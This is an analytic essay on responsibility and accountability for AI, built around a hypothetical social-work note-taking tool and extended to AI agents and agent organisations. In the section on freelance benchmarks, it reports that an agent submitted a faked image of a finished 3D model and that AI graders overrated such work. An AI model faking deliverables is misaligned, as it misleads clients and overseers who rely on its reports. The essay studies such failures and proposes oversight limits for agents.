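The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Van de Poel would agree that the job advertisement algorithm does not embody bias against women, because nobody designed it for that. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that an artefact's characteristics give people reasons to attribute values to it, and that computer scientists may speak of a value in the code if it helps them work. They object to such talk in public because it suggests that better code would solve the problem. Van de Poel's account also makes it easier to criticise a tool's maker. A note-taking tool that keeps all audio forever by default is badly designed for privacy, whichever department buys it. A buyer can usefully combine the two views by saying that the tool will protect privacy if the department does certain things, which the contract should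 list.

Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) warn in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* that a system that keeps learning may adapt in ways that "disembody" the values its designers gave it. A tool that learns from social workers' corrections might stop replacing neighbours' names if enough workers put the names back, so the monthly reading of 200 drafts has to continue after launch.

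### How committed people lose a concern

Someone has to turn a concern raised in a meeting with parents into a line in a specification, and the concern can be lost in the process. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) examines a field where the usual explanations, commercial pressure and indifference, don't seem sufficient. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems against human trafficking, including investigators, researchers, developers, business people and staff of civil society organisations. Almost everyone in this field wants to stop exploitation, but the interviewees disagreed about what responsible AI requires, and many lost or narrowed concerns when turning them into requirements.

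Do-Ngoc and Carmel follow a concern through four moments, which can overlap and feed back into one another. In **perception**, a person either recognises something as an ethical problem or does not. The maker of a support chatbot saw any trace of a conversation as a danger, since an abuser might find it. A dark web investigator saw traces as a way to find victims, and said that exploited people "have no right to privacy". Another investigator had almost nothing to say when asked whether demographic indicators could lead to profiling by nationality or race. This investigator did not defend profiling, but seemed to have no professional vocabulary for the worry.

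In **judgement**, people weigh a concern against others. A team building a screening tool for workers considered adding photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline practitioners supported this, but the team decided the risk of harm was too great. In a commercial setting, harm to workers was considered important mainly when it threatened investors or the company's reputation.

**Situated action** depends on whether people have the means to act on their judgement. One researcher developing a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea wanted to spend time with its future users. The researcher's fellowship provided no resources, contacts or mandate for this, and the researcher lost motivation. A developer, by contrast, left ethical questions to others, arguing that ethics is the responsibility of whoever applies a technology.

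In the last moment, **sociotechnical materialisation**, a concern either becomes part of the system or fails to. The chatbot's maker succeeded in building concerns into the system. The chatbot has no user accounts, doesn't collect IP addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a button for leaving quickly. The dark-web investigator's commitment to responsible AI became a routine of labelling, auditing and validating data. This routine improves reliability but doesn't address whether anyone should have collected the data. Some tools lapsed when staff left.

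Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on what people told them and did not watch anyone build or use a system. They interviewed no survivors or workers. Eleven of the 14 participants came through professional connections or referrals, so the study can't show how often concerns get lost at each moment. It also can't separate the influence of a profession from that of personality, since people who worry about privacy may choose to work in victim support. The interviews do establish that good intentions can coexist with very different designs, which casts doubt on training developers to care as a way to fix AI ethics.

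The four moments can also help diagnose why concerns get lost. Suppose parents raise 20 concerns about the note-taking tool. If only eight become norms, people in the department may not have recognised the others as ethical problems, or may have given other considerations more weight without saying so. If 18 become norms but only six become requirements, the project team probably lacks time or authority. If the provider builds features to address 15 of the concerns but only five still work a year later, nobody is responsible for maintaining them. More ethics training would do little to fix the last two problems.

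Do-Ngoc and Carmel add that assessors easily overlook what a team deliberately left out, such as the photographs. The municipality's table has the same gap. Suppose the department decided, after talking to parents, not to let the tool estimate a speaker's emotions from her voice. The finished system would show no sign of this, so unless somebody records the decision and the reasons for it, the next manager may take the missing feature for an oversight and switch it on.

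## Deciding who answers for what

A case note can meet all the municipality's written requirements and still be false. Suppose the mother's lawyer reads "Mother reports that she is unable to cope with the children" aloud in family court and asks who is responsible for it. The social worker signed the note, but the tool generated the sentence. Under the provider's contract, users must check all drafts. The manager who bought the tool has never seen the note.

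### Accountability, responsibility and transparency

Dignum's principles for such cases are accountability, responsibility and transparency (ART). In *Responsible Autonomy*, she presents them as extending three features that researchers had long used to characterise AI: autonomy, interactivity and adaptability. Her 2022 papers pair each principle with one of these features.

Responsibility is the counterpart to autonomy. The more a system does without direct human control, the more it matters who decided how far to automate and who remains in charge of the system. In the case-notes example, whoever decided that the tool would summarise visits as well as transcribe them is responsible for that decision, even if they never read a note.

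Accountability is needed because a system that interacts with people affects them, and they can reasonably expect reasons for its decisions. *The ART of AI Design* (2018), Dignum's post for Delft Design for Values, defines accountability as the need to explain and justify decisions to users and others with whom the system interacts. The mother could demand such an explanation for the sentence about her.

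Transparency addresses adaptation, because a system that learns may behave differently next month for reasons nobody recorded. People need to be able to inspect and reproduce how it decides and adapts, and to know where its data came from. If the tool starts leaving out qualifications in May, the department has to find out whether the provider changed the model or the tool learned from hurried corrections.

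The pairs are a good way to remember the principles, but they aren't exclusive. For example, a model that never changes can be just as hard to inspect as one that does.

Dignum's definition of responsibility has also changed. In 2017 it included causing an outcome, so she could call an algorithm the "directly responsible entity" for its decision. In her 2019 textbook, she wrote that responsibility can never lie with an AI system, because an artefact is not a responsible actor. The statements are compatible if the first is only about causes, as when people say ice was responsible for a crash. Still, Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019), in *Implementing Ethics in AI*, had reason to call responsibility the least accurately defined part of ART.

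*Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021), a later paper that Dignum co-wrote, is clearer. It treats responsibility as forward-looking, concerned with preventing harm, and accountability as backward-looking, concerned with explaining what happened. A social worker is responsible for checking a draft on the evening of the visit, and accountable for it when the judge asks about it eight months later. Transparency gives her the evidence she needs both times.

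*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) divides accountability into three phases. Someone gives an account of what they did, the other party questions it, and that party then reaches a judgement, which may have consequences. A provider that sends the mother a page about how its model works has completed at most the first phase.

### The chain of responsibility

Dignum's chain of responsibility links an AI system's behaviour to its user, owner, manufacturer, developer and anyone else whose actions contributed to that behaviour. When a system refuses a mortgage or helps to decide on parole, her textbook includes the data providers and the legislator who authorised such applications among those who might be responsible. She wants a chain of responsibility even when nobody could have anticipated what the system would do.

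In the case-notes example, a sentence in the court report was copied from a signed note, which the tool had drafted. The provider's product manager had limited drafts to 150 words, which left little room for qualifications. The social worker signed quickly because her manager had filled the hours the tool saved with extra visits. The manager added those visits because the municipal council had already counted the savings in its budget.

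"Chain" is a slightly misleading word, since the contributions come from several directions and a change to any of them might have kept "some evenings" in the note. Being in the chain also does little to show that someone is responsible. Methnani and colleagues include everyone who influences the technology or is influenced by it, which would put the mother in the chain too, even though she never saw the summary and is not responsible for it.

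A usable chain therefore has to include more than who took part. Stahl (2023), in *Embedding responsibility in intelligent systems*, breaks a responsibility relationship into the party who is responsible, what they are responsible for, and the authority that holds them to it, usually along with a norm and some sanction or reward. The department could write, "The provider answers to the municipality for the length limit, under the contract's accuracy clause, and forfeits part of its fee if it breaches the clause." "The provider is responsible for quality" would be much less useful in a dispute because it leaves out the authority, the norm and the sanction, and is vague about what the provider must do.

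Stahl also argues that an ecosystem of people and technology can't itself be responsible, because it has no awareness and can't react to punishment. He still calls such an ecosystem responsible if it makes clear who is answerable. Dignum's chain can fairly be held to the same standard.

### Many hands

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate it with a partly automated car. Different companies make the car, its digital systems and the machine learning, and other drivers supply data. Public agencies set the standards, regulate the traffic and license the driver. If the car crashes, each of these parties can blame the others.

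Software components make it even harder to assign responsibility, a problem Coeckelbergh (2019) calls "many things" in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*. The foundation model behind the case-notes tool affects the wording but can't be held responsible for it, so the chain of responsibility has to lead to whoever chose the model and accepted its updates. In two of the three Finnish healthcare projects that Vakkuri and colleagues studied, developers used components from other companies largely as black boxes. The chain will often break at such a component unless a contract requires its supplier to disclose changes.

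Dignum's chain solves the part of the problem that comes from not knowing who did what, provided that people set it up beforehand. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021), an analysis of 16 ethical guidelines, quotes one that calls for a "continuous chain of responsibility for all roles" in design and implementation. The paper notes that such a chain requires documented and monitored processes.

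The chain doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among people who each contributed a little. If the length limit, the extra visits and the hurried signature were all necessary for the error, a record of events can't show whether the social worker deserves a tenth of the blame or half. Somebody has to judge that, or the parties have to agree on shares in a contract beforehand.

### The responsibility gap

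Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reconstruct his argument, people can be responsible only for what they can know about and control. Machines that learn from their surroundings become very hard or impossible to predict and control. Society must therefore either do without learning machines or accept that no one is responsible for some of what they do.

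A weak point in the argument is that people can often predict how frequently a system will fail but not any particular failure. Nobody could have known that the tool would drop "some evenings" from this note. But if the trial showed serious distortions in 3 per cent of signed notes, the department knew to expect about 18 a week among 600 notes. It can answer for accepting that rate, for its choice of safeguards and for how it treats the families affected. This leaves a gap in responsibility for kinds of failure that a careful trial would not have revealed.

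Some philosophers worry less about the gaps in responsibility that remain. *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies* argues that AI doesn't necessarily create a gap, and that a gap wouldn't necessarily be a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller, who compare AI with bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that no one is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if it lowers the overall risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

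Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are tolerable, but reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while people still dispute what it means for AI. This reply is convincing for new uses of AI, though it should become less so as trials and incident records accumulate.

They also divide the responsibility gap into four, which can arise even with software that doesn't learn.

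| Gap | What is missing | In the case-notes example | What the chain can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who meets the conditions for blame | Nobody intended or foresaw the false sentence | Only describe it, unless it exposes negligence |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part | The social worker can't say why she accepted "unable to cope" | Help, if the department kept the draft and the recording |
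| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to citizens | The municipality refers the mother to a company that won't discuss its model | Resolve it, if a named official must answer and the contract gives her the information |
| Active responsibility | People who see their duties and are able and willing to fulfil them | The provider's designers regard errors as the user's concern | Make duties explicit, but not supply the time or will to fulfil them |

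The public accountability gap often results from how an organisation arranges its work. Caseworkers used to exercise most of the discretion in public agencies. Digital systems have moved much of it to the IT experts who turn legislation into software, whom citizens rarely meet. A municipality can name the official who approved the tool's template without solving any technical problem.

The active responsibility gap is harder to close. One team that Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed was building a diagnostic speech-recognition tool that might affect how doctors diagnose memory illness. The developers thought it was enough to leave responsibility with the user and stress that the tool made no formal diagnosis. Across the three projects, developers did feel accountable for bugs and data security, and already had working methods for both. The study covers only eight people working on prototypes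 in 2019, but it suggests that naming a duty has little effect unless people also have a routine for carrying it out.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. Blaming the person nearest the system protects the technology's reputation.

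Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started it, and designers had built a control room that misled its operators.

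In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She may well have been inattentive, but decades of research on automation had shown that people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over in a second.

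Operators aren't always blamed. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press attributed them to a computer error. The operators couldn't see the malfunction, and investigators had spent months studying the causes before the story became public. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. She chose a few famous cases and studied American perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, so her work can't show how common the pattern is.

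A chain of responsibility can worsen a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. The social worker's signature is recorded with her name, the date and the time, while the decision to limit drafts to 150 words may be recorded only in an old email at the provider. Anyone following the chain to find a responsible person will reach her first and may stop there. To protect her, the record has to show what each person was able to do.

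### A test for each decision

According to *Understanding responsibility in Responsible AI* (Constantinescu, Voinea and colleagues, 2021), philosophers have traditionally held people morally responsible only if they know the relevant facts and choose freely among alternatives. Coeckelbergh emphasises that control also has a time dimension, which matters a great deal with fast or tiring automated systems. An organisation can turn these conditions into a procedure.

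1. List the decisions that shaped the outcome, including defaults that nobody discussed.
2. Write down who took each decision and who would get the blame if it went wrong.
3. Record whether that person had the authority to decide otherwise, the knowledge to see the problem and the time to act. Use evidence such as contracts, test results and work schedules.
4. Flag anyone who would get the blame without having all three. Give them what they lack, or move the responsibility to whoever withheld it.
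5. Flag any decision for which nobody answers, and assign it.

The table applies this to the false sentence.

| Decision | Who took it | Blame now? | Authority | Knowledge | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit drafts to 150 words | Product manager | No | Yes | Yes, from the provider's tests | Yes |
| Fill the saved hours with visits | Department manager | No | Yes | Yes, from work schedules | Yes |
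| Sign the draft | Social worker | Yes | Yes | Yes, she heard the mother | **No** |
| Copy the sentence into the court report | Colleague | Yes | Yes | **No**, she had only the note | Yes |
| Leave the note uncorrected | Mother, whom the court holds to it | Yes | **No** | **No**, she never saw it | **No** |

Only two people pass every part of the test, and all the blame falls on others. Real cases will rarely be this clear.

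After the two extra visits, the social worker has only 20 minutes of the saved time left each week to check 12 drafts. That gives her 100 seconds per draft, which is hardly enough to read it and far too little to compare it with a recording. If the manager cancelled one of these 90-minute visits, the social worker would have 110 minutes for 11 drafts, or ten minutes each. With that time to check them, she would deserve more of the blame for signing a false note.

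The other flagged problems need different fixes. The department could give the colleague access to the recorded passage and show the mother the note before it goes into the file. The contract should make the provider answer for the length limit, and the head of social work should answer for how the department uses the hours saved.

People could exploit this test by staying ignorant. A manager who never opens the error reports would lack knowledge and appear blameless. "Knowledge" should therefore include whatever the person's role required them to find out, and a lack of time should not excuse them if they caused the delay. The yes-or-no entries also leave out differences of degree. The social worker could have refused to sign until the morning, so lack of time reduces her responsibility but doesn't remove it.

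The test also leaves open who should repair the harm. Even if nobody deserved blame, the municipality could correct the note, apologise and pay compensation, since it chose the tool and benefits from it.

### What a signature can achieve

A signature identifies the person who has to explain a note and gives that person a reason to read it. It also marks when a draft becomes a record. But it can't show that the signer checked anything, and it doesn't give them information they lacked.

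The same applies to human review in general. Methnani and colleagues argue that the presence of a human isn't enough for meaningful control, because the person may know too little or be unable to influence the parts of the system that matter. Requiring approval of every step can also create a bottleneck, which encourages people to approve things faster. Elish reports that pilots' awareness generally declines as automation increases, and that their skills deteriorate without use. A social worker who has edited drafts for three years may find it harder to write a careful note herself.

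To measure how well its reviews work, the department could put 20 known distortions into training drafts and give staff 100 seconds to check each draft, then repeat the exercise with different drafts and ten minutes for each. If they find five distortions the first time and 15 the second, the manager knows how much accuracy the department loses by fitting in the extra visit. If they find five both times, more time won't help much, and the department needs a better way to show reviewers what the tool left out.

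According to Kudina and van de Poel, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose "defeaters", system warnings that tell users when they have reason to distrust an output. The idea is based partly on how aviation reduces errors. The note-taking tool, for example, could highlight each sentence where it had removed a word such as "sometimes". The warnings would have to be rare enough for people to keep reading them.

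### How the mother can object

All these checks depend on professionals, and the mother may notice an error they have missed. Alfrink and colleagues propose making AI "contestable by design". In Kudina and van de Poel's summary, a contestable system responds to challenges through features such as human review and requests for intervention. Its developers also use disagreement to improve it. The ability to object is then part of the sociotechnical system from the start, like the template or the microphone.

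Methnani and colleagues point out that a person who contests a decision needs to know whether it was correct and permissible, which depends on the wider context as well as on the algorithm. An explanation of the system is therefore not enough. For example, "The tool shortened your conversation to 150 words" may be accurate, but it doesn't establish whether the mother can cope with her children.

In a workable route, the department would first tell her that the note exists and that a tool drafted it. She would get the note and the recorded passage, and could ask for a review by someone other than the social worker who signed it. The reviewer would need the power to change the note and would have to finish before the court hearing. The department would then send the correction to everyone who received the original, including the court, because a corrected file is of little use to her if the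 judge still has the old sentence.

Cranefield and Oren list four remedies that can result from an accountability process, and the list helps in deciding what she should get. Correcting the note would be redress, and she might also receive compensation for the harm it caused. The department could sanction anyone who had ignored the rules. It should also prevent a repetition, for example by having the provider change the length limit, because an apology and a corrected note alone would leave the next family exposed to the same fault.

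Families' objections are a poor measure of how often the tool fails. If 18 notes a week contain serious distortions and 5% of affected families object, the department will hear of fewer than one a week. Families who fear losing their children may be the least likely to complain, so the department still has to check a sample of notes itself.

### The law in December 2026

The EU AI Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. Constantino argues in *Accountable AI* that accountability requires both, since developers and the organisations that use AI each control part of what happens. For systems it classes as high-risk, the Act requires providers to manage risks, document the system, enable logging and, under Article 14, design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system and give oversight to people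 with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That comes close to the test above, although the article covers time only if "support" includes it.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date of these duties for most high-risk uses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as deciding on public benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An organisation should check the Official Journal of the EU for the date in force before relying on any of these.

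The high-risk duties may not apply to the case-notes tool. The Act's list covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, and a tool that only drafts notes probably falls outside it. If the department started using the tool to score families' eligibility for help, it could become high-risk. Under Article 25, the department could then acquire a provider's duties as well as its own.

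The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects, even without proof that the manufacturer was at fault. In technically complex cases, courts can presume a defect or a causal link under certain conditions. Only certain kinds of damage count, such as physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or loss of property or data. A false sentence or a lost custody case would not qualify by itself.

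Liability without fault helps victims because it can compensate them despite a culpability gap. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that new liability rules are enough. A company can pay the mother without anyone explaining the note to her or changing how the department works.

EU data protection law gives the mother a right to see her personal data and have inaccurate data corrected. It also lets people contest certain decisions a system makes without human involvement. Because the social worker signs the note, the right to contest may not apply, so a signature that does little to improve the note could still reduce the mother's rights.

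Professional rules mostly concern the person who signs the work. In the UK, the General Medical Council requires doctors to keep clear and accurate records, and does not exempt records drafted by software. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties of competence, confidentiality and honesty towards courts to generative AI. Under the opinion, how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. Courts have penalised lawyers who filed invented citations.

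These rules give clients someone to complain about, but a professional body can usually discipline only its own members. It can take away a social worker's licence over a false note, but it cannot discipline the product manager who set the length limit. A social worker with 100 seconds per draft should therefore tell her manager in writing that this is too little time, and keep a copy.

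## When the system acts as an agent

So far, the case-notes tool has only drafted notes for a social worker to sign. An AI agent is a system that works on a task over many steps and takes actions itself. As an agent, the tool could also file the note, book the next visit, request attendance records from the children's school and send a report to the court. The social worker might learn of these steps only afterwards.

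AI agents test two premises of Dignum's account: that AI systems are tools "fully under the control" of their owners or users, and that they are largely incapable of understanding the meaning and context of what they do. The claim about control was already awkward in the 2022 keynote, where Dignum also complains that algorithms are too complex for people to inspect. It is harder to defend for an agent, because its owner can neither see how it reaches a decision nor approve everything it does.

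### Tarnoff's objection

*The AI Paradox* compares today's AI to a car without brakes or seat belts, and argues that because people build AI, "we control and are responsible for its trajectory and choices". In his review of the book, Tarnoff objects that making something doesn't guarantee control over it. He replies that anyone can open up a car and see how it works, and that the driver controls what it does. A language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, so engineers know in general why it works, but they can't say precisely why it gives a particular answer. Tarnoff prefers Dignum's passing comparison to Frankenstein's monster, which its maker assembled from human parts and then could not control.

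The choice of comparison affects policy. Dignum defends regulation by comparing it to brakes, which let cars go faster. Tarnoff answers that if language models are only partly obedient, it is unwise to help the industry put them everywhere. He proposes containment, which would restrict AI to certain areas and functions.

Tarnoff overstates the contrast a little. Modern cars run software that their drivers can't inspect, and people have long had to answer for things they don't fully control. Dog owners, for example, keep their dogs on leads because they can't know what the dogs will do when a child runs past.

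Dignum's best reply to Tarnoff distinguishes an owner's control over each thing a system does from control over whether to use it, where, and what to connect it to. Tarnoff shows that owners of language models lack the first kind. Dignum meant the second kind when she told the Carnegie Council that people can choose not to build AI. Tarnoff's own remedy, containment, also assumes that people have the second kind. Dignum added in the interview that AI built on rules, plans and causal relations is more transparent and easier to govern than AI that learns from data, so nobody has to choose the less transparent kind.

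The reply supports her claim about responsibility, but doesn't justify the word "fully". A more defensible version is that owners should give a system only as much power as they can supervise, and must answer for it if they give it more. An organisation that follows this rule by choosing a simpler system it can control gives up more as opaque agents become more capable.

### How far agents have come

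*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Each project includes a brief, the necessary files and the work that a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's to judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded in 2.5 per cent of projects.

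Xinzhiyuan (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, reported that by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record, at 16.1 per cent. In November, Anthropic announced a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. On 240 projects, that score would mean 99 successes, up from six thirteen months earlier. Better models account for only part of the rise. The agents tested in July also had a second AI to open the finished files, check them against the brief and send faulty work back. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, three times its rivals' limit.

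The index leaves out a lot of professional work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve physical labour, interaction with people or a long wait for results. A visit to a family would therefore not qualify, although the paperwork afterwards is closer to what the index measures.

The July tests also show a risk in using one AI to supervise another. According to Xinzhiyuan, automated graders overrated GPT-5.5's work almost threefold. In a 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of the finished object, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model and checking its geometry. An AI reviewer can apparently help an agent improve its work and still misjudge whether the work is good enough.

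### Which claims depend on weak AI

Dignum's claim about meaning and context is the most open to challenge. Researchers still dispute whether language models understand anything, and Tarnoff points out that part of the dispute is about what words like "comprehension" mean. An employer doesn't have to settle that dispute, because an agent that turns two briefs in five into acceptable work has handled enough context for someone to give it the job. The book's picture of AI as a helper that does the busywork while people do the creative part is dated for the same reason, since much of the index consists of design work.

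Some newer criticisms are also becoming outdated. Virginia Dignum wrote *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) with her husband Frank, who specialises in multi-agent systems. The paper describes agents as fragile when a task needs sustained reasoning over a long time. Eight months later, the index no longer supported the rule of thumb that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, although the rule does hold in programming.

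Other claims don't depend on AI being weak. An agent that did all the paperwork perfectly would still do it for the municipality, and the mother would still have no say in what it was for. Dignum's concern about power becomes more pressing with agents, because a department that relies on one company's agent for notes, appointments and letters will find it much harder to leave that company than a department that only rents a drafting tool.

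Dignum's claim that responsibility lies only with people falls in between. It requires AI to lack whatever makes it appropriate to blame someone, but it doesn't require AI to be bad at its work, since a brilliant agent might still be unable to answer for its actions.

### Could the AI itself be responsible?

In *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders*, Lima and Cha (2020) object that Dignum's textbook defines "responsible AI" in a way that makes everyone responsible except the AI. They ask whether the AI could share responsibility with its developers and users. The answer depends on what responsibility means.

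Lima and Cha use an account in which blame requires moral agency, a causal role, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. They concede that AI meets only the causal condition. But people look first for what caused a harm and only then at the state of mind behind it, so they may well blame an AI that plainly caused it. Accountability requires the capacity to act responsibly, and Lima and Cha argue that AI lacks this too because it doesn't grasp the moral consequences of its actions.

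Lima and Cha's strongest case is for liability, since the law often makes a party pay without asking whether it is a moral agent. An AI could be liable if the law made it a legal person and it had assets or insurance to pay with. The European Parliament considered such a status in 2017. Lima and Cha argue that this status might help close the responsibility gap, and that making companies pay for everything could hurt innovation in the long run. They admit that it would leave some problems unsolved, including how an AI would compensate anyone.

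Dignum answers in the keynote that responsible AI must not become a way to shift responsibility from people to machines. This doesn't fully answer Lima and Cha's proposal, which is to hold AI responsible alongside people. Their proposal runs into difficulty when someone has to pay for damage. Suppose the department's agent is a legal person with €50,000, and it causes €80,000 of damage to a family. If the family can claim the other €30,000 from the municipality, the agent's fund is just insurance for the municipality. If the family can't, the municipality has limited its own liability by setting up the fund. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and two legal scholars warned in 2017 that people could use electronic persons as liability shields in this way.

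Lima and Cha also cite their own earlier research, in which people wanted to hold AI liable although they knew it did not meet the usual preconditions for punishment. This is a reason for caution, because if the public is satisfied with blaming the software, the manager who connected it to the court's inbox may never have to explain that decision.

A future AI that understood moral reasons and had something to lose would reopen the question, but scores on freelance projects are not evidence that a system meets either condition.

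### Organisations made of agents

Dignum designed organisations for software agents long before she became known for her work on ethics. Her model, OperA, comes from her doctoral thesis, *A Model for Organizational Interaction* (2004). *An Agent-Mediated Approach to the Support of Knowledge Sharing in Organizations* (Dignum, Dignum and Meyer, 2004) applies it to a large Dutch insurer. The insurer had built a shared database for its experts on non-life insurance, but a year later the experts hardly used it. A survey found that they preferred to share knowledge within a trusted group, on terms they negotiated each time. Dignum and colleagues therefore designed a "Knowledge Market" in which each expert would have a personal agent.

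OperA describes such a market in three layers. The **organisational model** defines roles and their objectives, rights and norms, regardless of which agent fills them. Some roles keep order, such as a gatekeeper who admits participants, a notary who registers agreements and a monitor who watches deadlines. The **social model** records the terms on which a particular agent takes a role, much as an employment contract does. For example, the agent of an expert called Anne may read three of the knowledge bases, and must publish what she receives in one of them if its owner allows it.

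The **interaction model** contains agreements between agents. For example, Anne must send Bob a report on competitors' prices within a week. Bob then has three days to comment on it and a month to share his new pricing concept. He must tell Anne if the concept will be late. A participant who breaks an agreement gets lower priority in later exchanges.

This design has advantages for today's agents because it specifies landmarks, meaning results that the agents must reach in a certain order or by a certain time, and leaves the steps between them to the agents. It also does not depend on how an agent works inside, so an organisation could replace one language model with another without changing the role.

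There is little evidence that the approach works. The prototype handled only an exchange between two agents through a matchmaker, and the agents used points as currency instead of negotiating favours. Dignum and colleagues left user testing for later.

Dignum has since connected this work to governance. Her 2025 keynote *Responsible AI and Autonomous Agents* promised to examine how coordination among agents can inform compliance with regulation. In their more concrete 2025 paper, she and Frank Dignum argue that language models are not predictable components, and so accept the factual core of Tarnoff's objection. In one example, an agent has to make an appointment with someone who is unavailable, so it makes one with somebody else. They consider a wrong action worse, in some sense, than no action, because other agents may build on it for many steps before anyone notices, and somebody then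 has to undo all those steps.

They suggest starting with a conventional agent that has explicit goals and using a language model for particular parts of the task. The conventional agent can then check the result. This would work well for an appointment, where software can compare two names, but badly for a case note, because no simple rule can determine whether leaving out "some evenings" changed what the mother meant.

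Dignum and Dignum think a list of prohibitions isn't enough either, because people sometimes rightly break a norm, as when a man speeds because his partner is about to give birth. People also understand the limits of a role without a list. A boss can ask a secretary to bring coffee to a meeting, but not to the boss's home. Dignum and Dignum want agents to know when to obey an order and when to question it, but they report no experiments and don't explain how software would recognise a justified exception. Until someone explains this, an office agent that meets an unusual case should stop and ask.

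### An agent in the social work department

*Behind the Paper*, a researcher's essay on the move from AI assistants to agents, points out that accountability can erode even when humans remain involved, if roles and boundaries become blurred. The municipality should therefore write down the agent's role before switching it on. The table shows what that description might include.

| Task | What the agent may do | What it must report |
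|---|---|---|
| Case note | Draft it, but not sign or file it | Every qualification it left out of the summary |
| Next visit | Book it within the social worker's free hours, and only with her | The time, to her and the family, or the fact that no time is free before the deadline |
| School attendance records | Request them once she has approved the wording | What it asked, whom, and on what legal basis |
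| Report to the family court | Collect the documents, but not send them | A warning five working days before the deadline |
| Its own instructions and access | Change nothing | Any task that seems to require a change, to the head of social work |

The words "only with her" rule out the appointment mistake. The school request needs approval because asking the question tells the school that social workers are visiting the family. Dignum and Dignum describe a similar problem. Someone who wants to avoid a visitor has his agent ask the host's agent whether it knows when the visitor will arrive. If the host's agent doesn't know, it should say so, but it might instead ask the visitor and explain who wanted to know and why. Older agent systems had separate message types for "tell me if you know" and "find out for me", but everyday English often doesn't distinguish them.

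Approval matters most where mistakes are hard to undo. Suppose the agent takes eight actions after a social worker signs the note for each visit, or 4,800 actions a week across 600 visits. If it gets 99 per cent of them right, 48 will be wrong. A social worker with ten visits and 80 minutes to spare could give each of her 80 actions one minute. If only one action in eight needs her approval, she has eight minutes for each. About 42 wrong actions a week would go through without approval, so the department should let the agent act alone only where the result is easy to reverse.

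The records software should enforce these limits, because a language model may not always follow instructions and outsiders may also try to misuse the agent. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, cite a disclosure by Anthropic that attackers had exploited an AI system's ability to act. If the software gives the agent no means of sending letters to the court, the agent can't send a false one, no matter who instructs it.

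OperA's monitor would be useful here too. If the court sets a hearing date, the agent must tell the social worker the same day. If it doesn't, the monitor alerts her manager, and the department suspends the agent's access to court letters until someone has found the cause. A simple program can check this rule by comparing the two dates. A person should check whether a note is fair to the family, given how badly the automated graders judged freelance work.

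### Agents that give accounts

Most proposals for accountable AI treat the system as something for people to inspect. Cranefield and Oren ask what an agent would need to take part in the accountability process. It would have to allow for possible questions when planning its work, decide which information to keep, and answer follow-up questions. It might also have to demand an account from another agent.

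They illustrate this with an invented earthquake. A robot carrying supplies gives way to a rescue robot, takes another route and meets an obstacle that isn't on its map. The delivery is hours late, and the wounded get much worse. The human operator asks the robot why it didn't request a new aerial survey. It answers that its rules allow this only if the map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour for all the robots. She also orders more frequent mapping and postpones maintenance on the drones to make time for it. A few days later several drones stop working, and her supervisor finds that she never consulted a technician.

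In the story, the operator learned through the questioning phase about a bad rule that nobody had thought to look for, which shows what questioning could add to a log. The story isn't evidence that real agents would answer so usefully. The later failure was the operator's own, so somebody still had to hold her to account, even though the robots on the team were accountable too.

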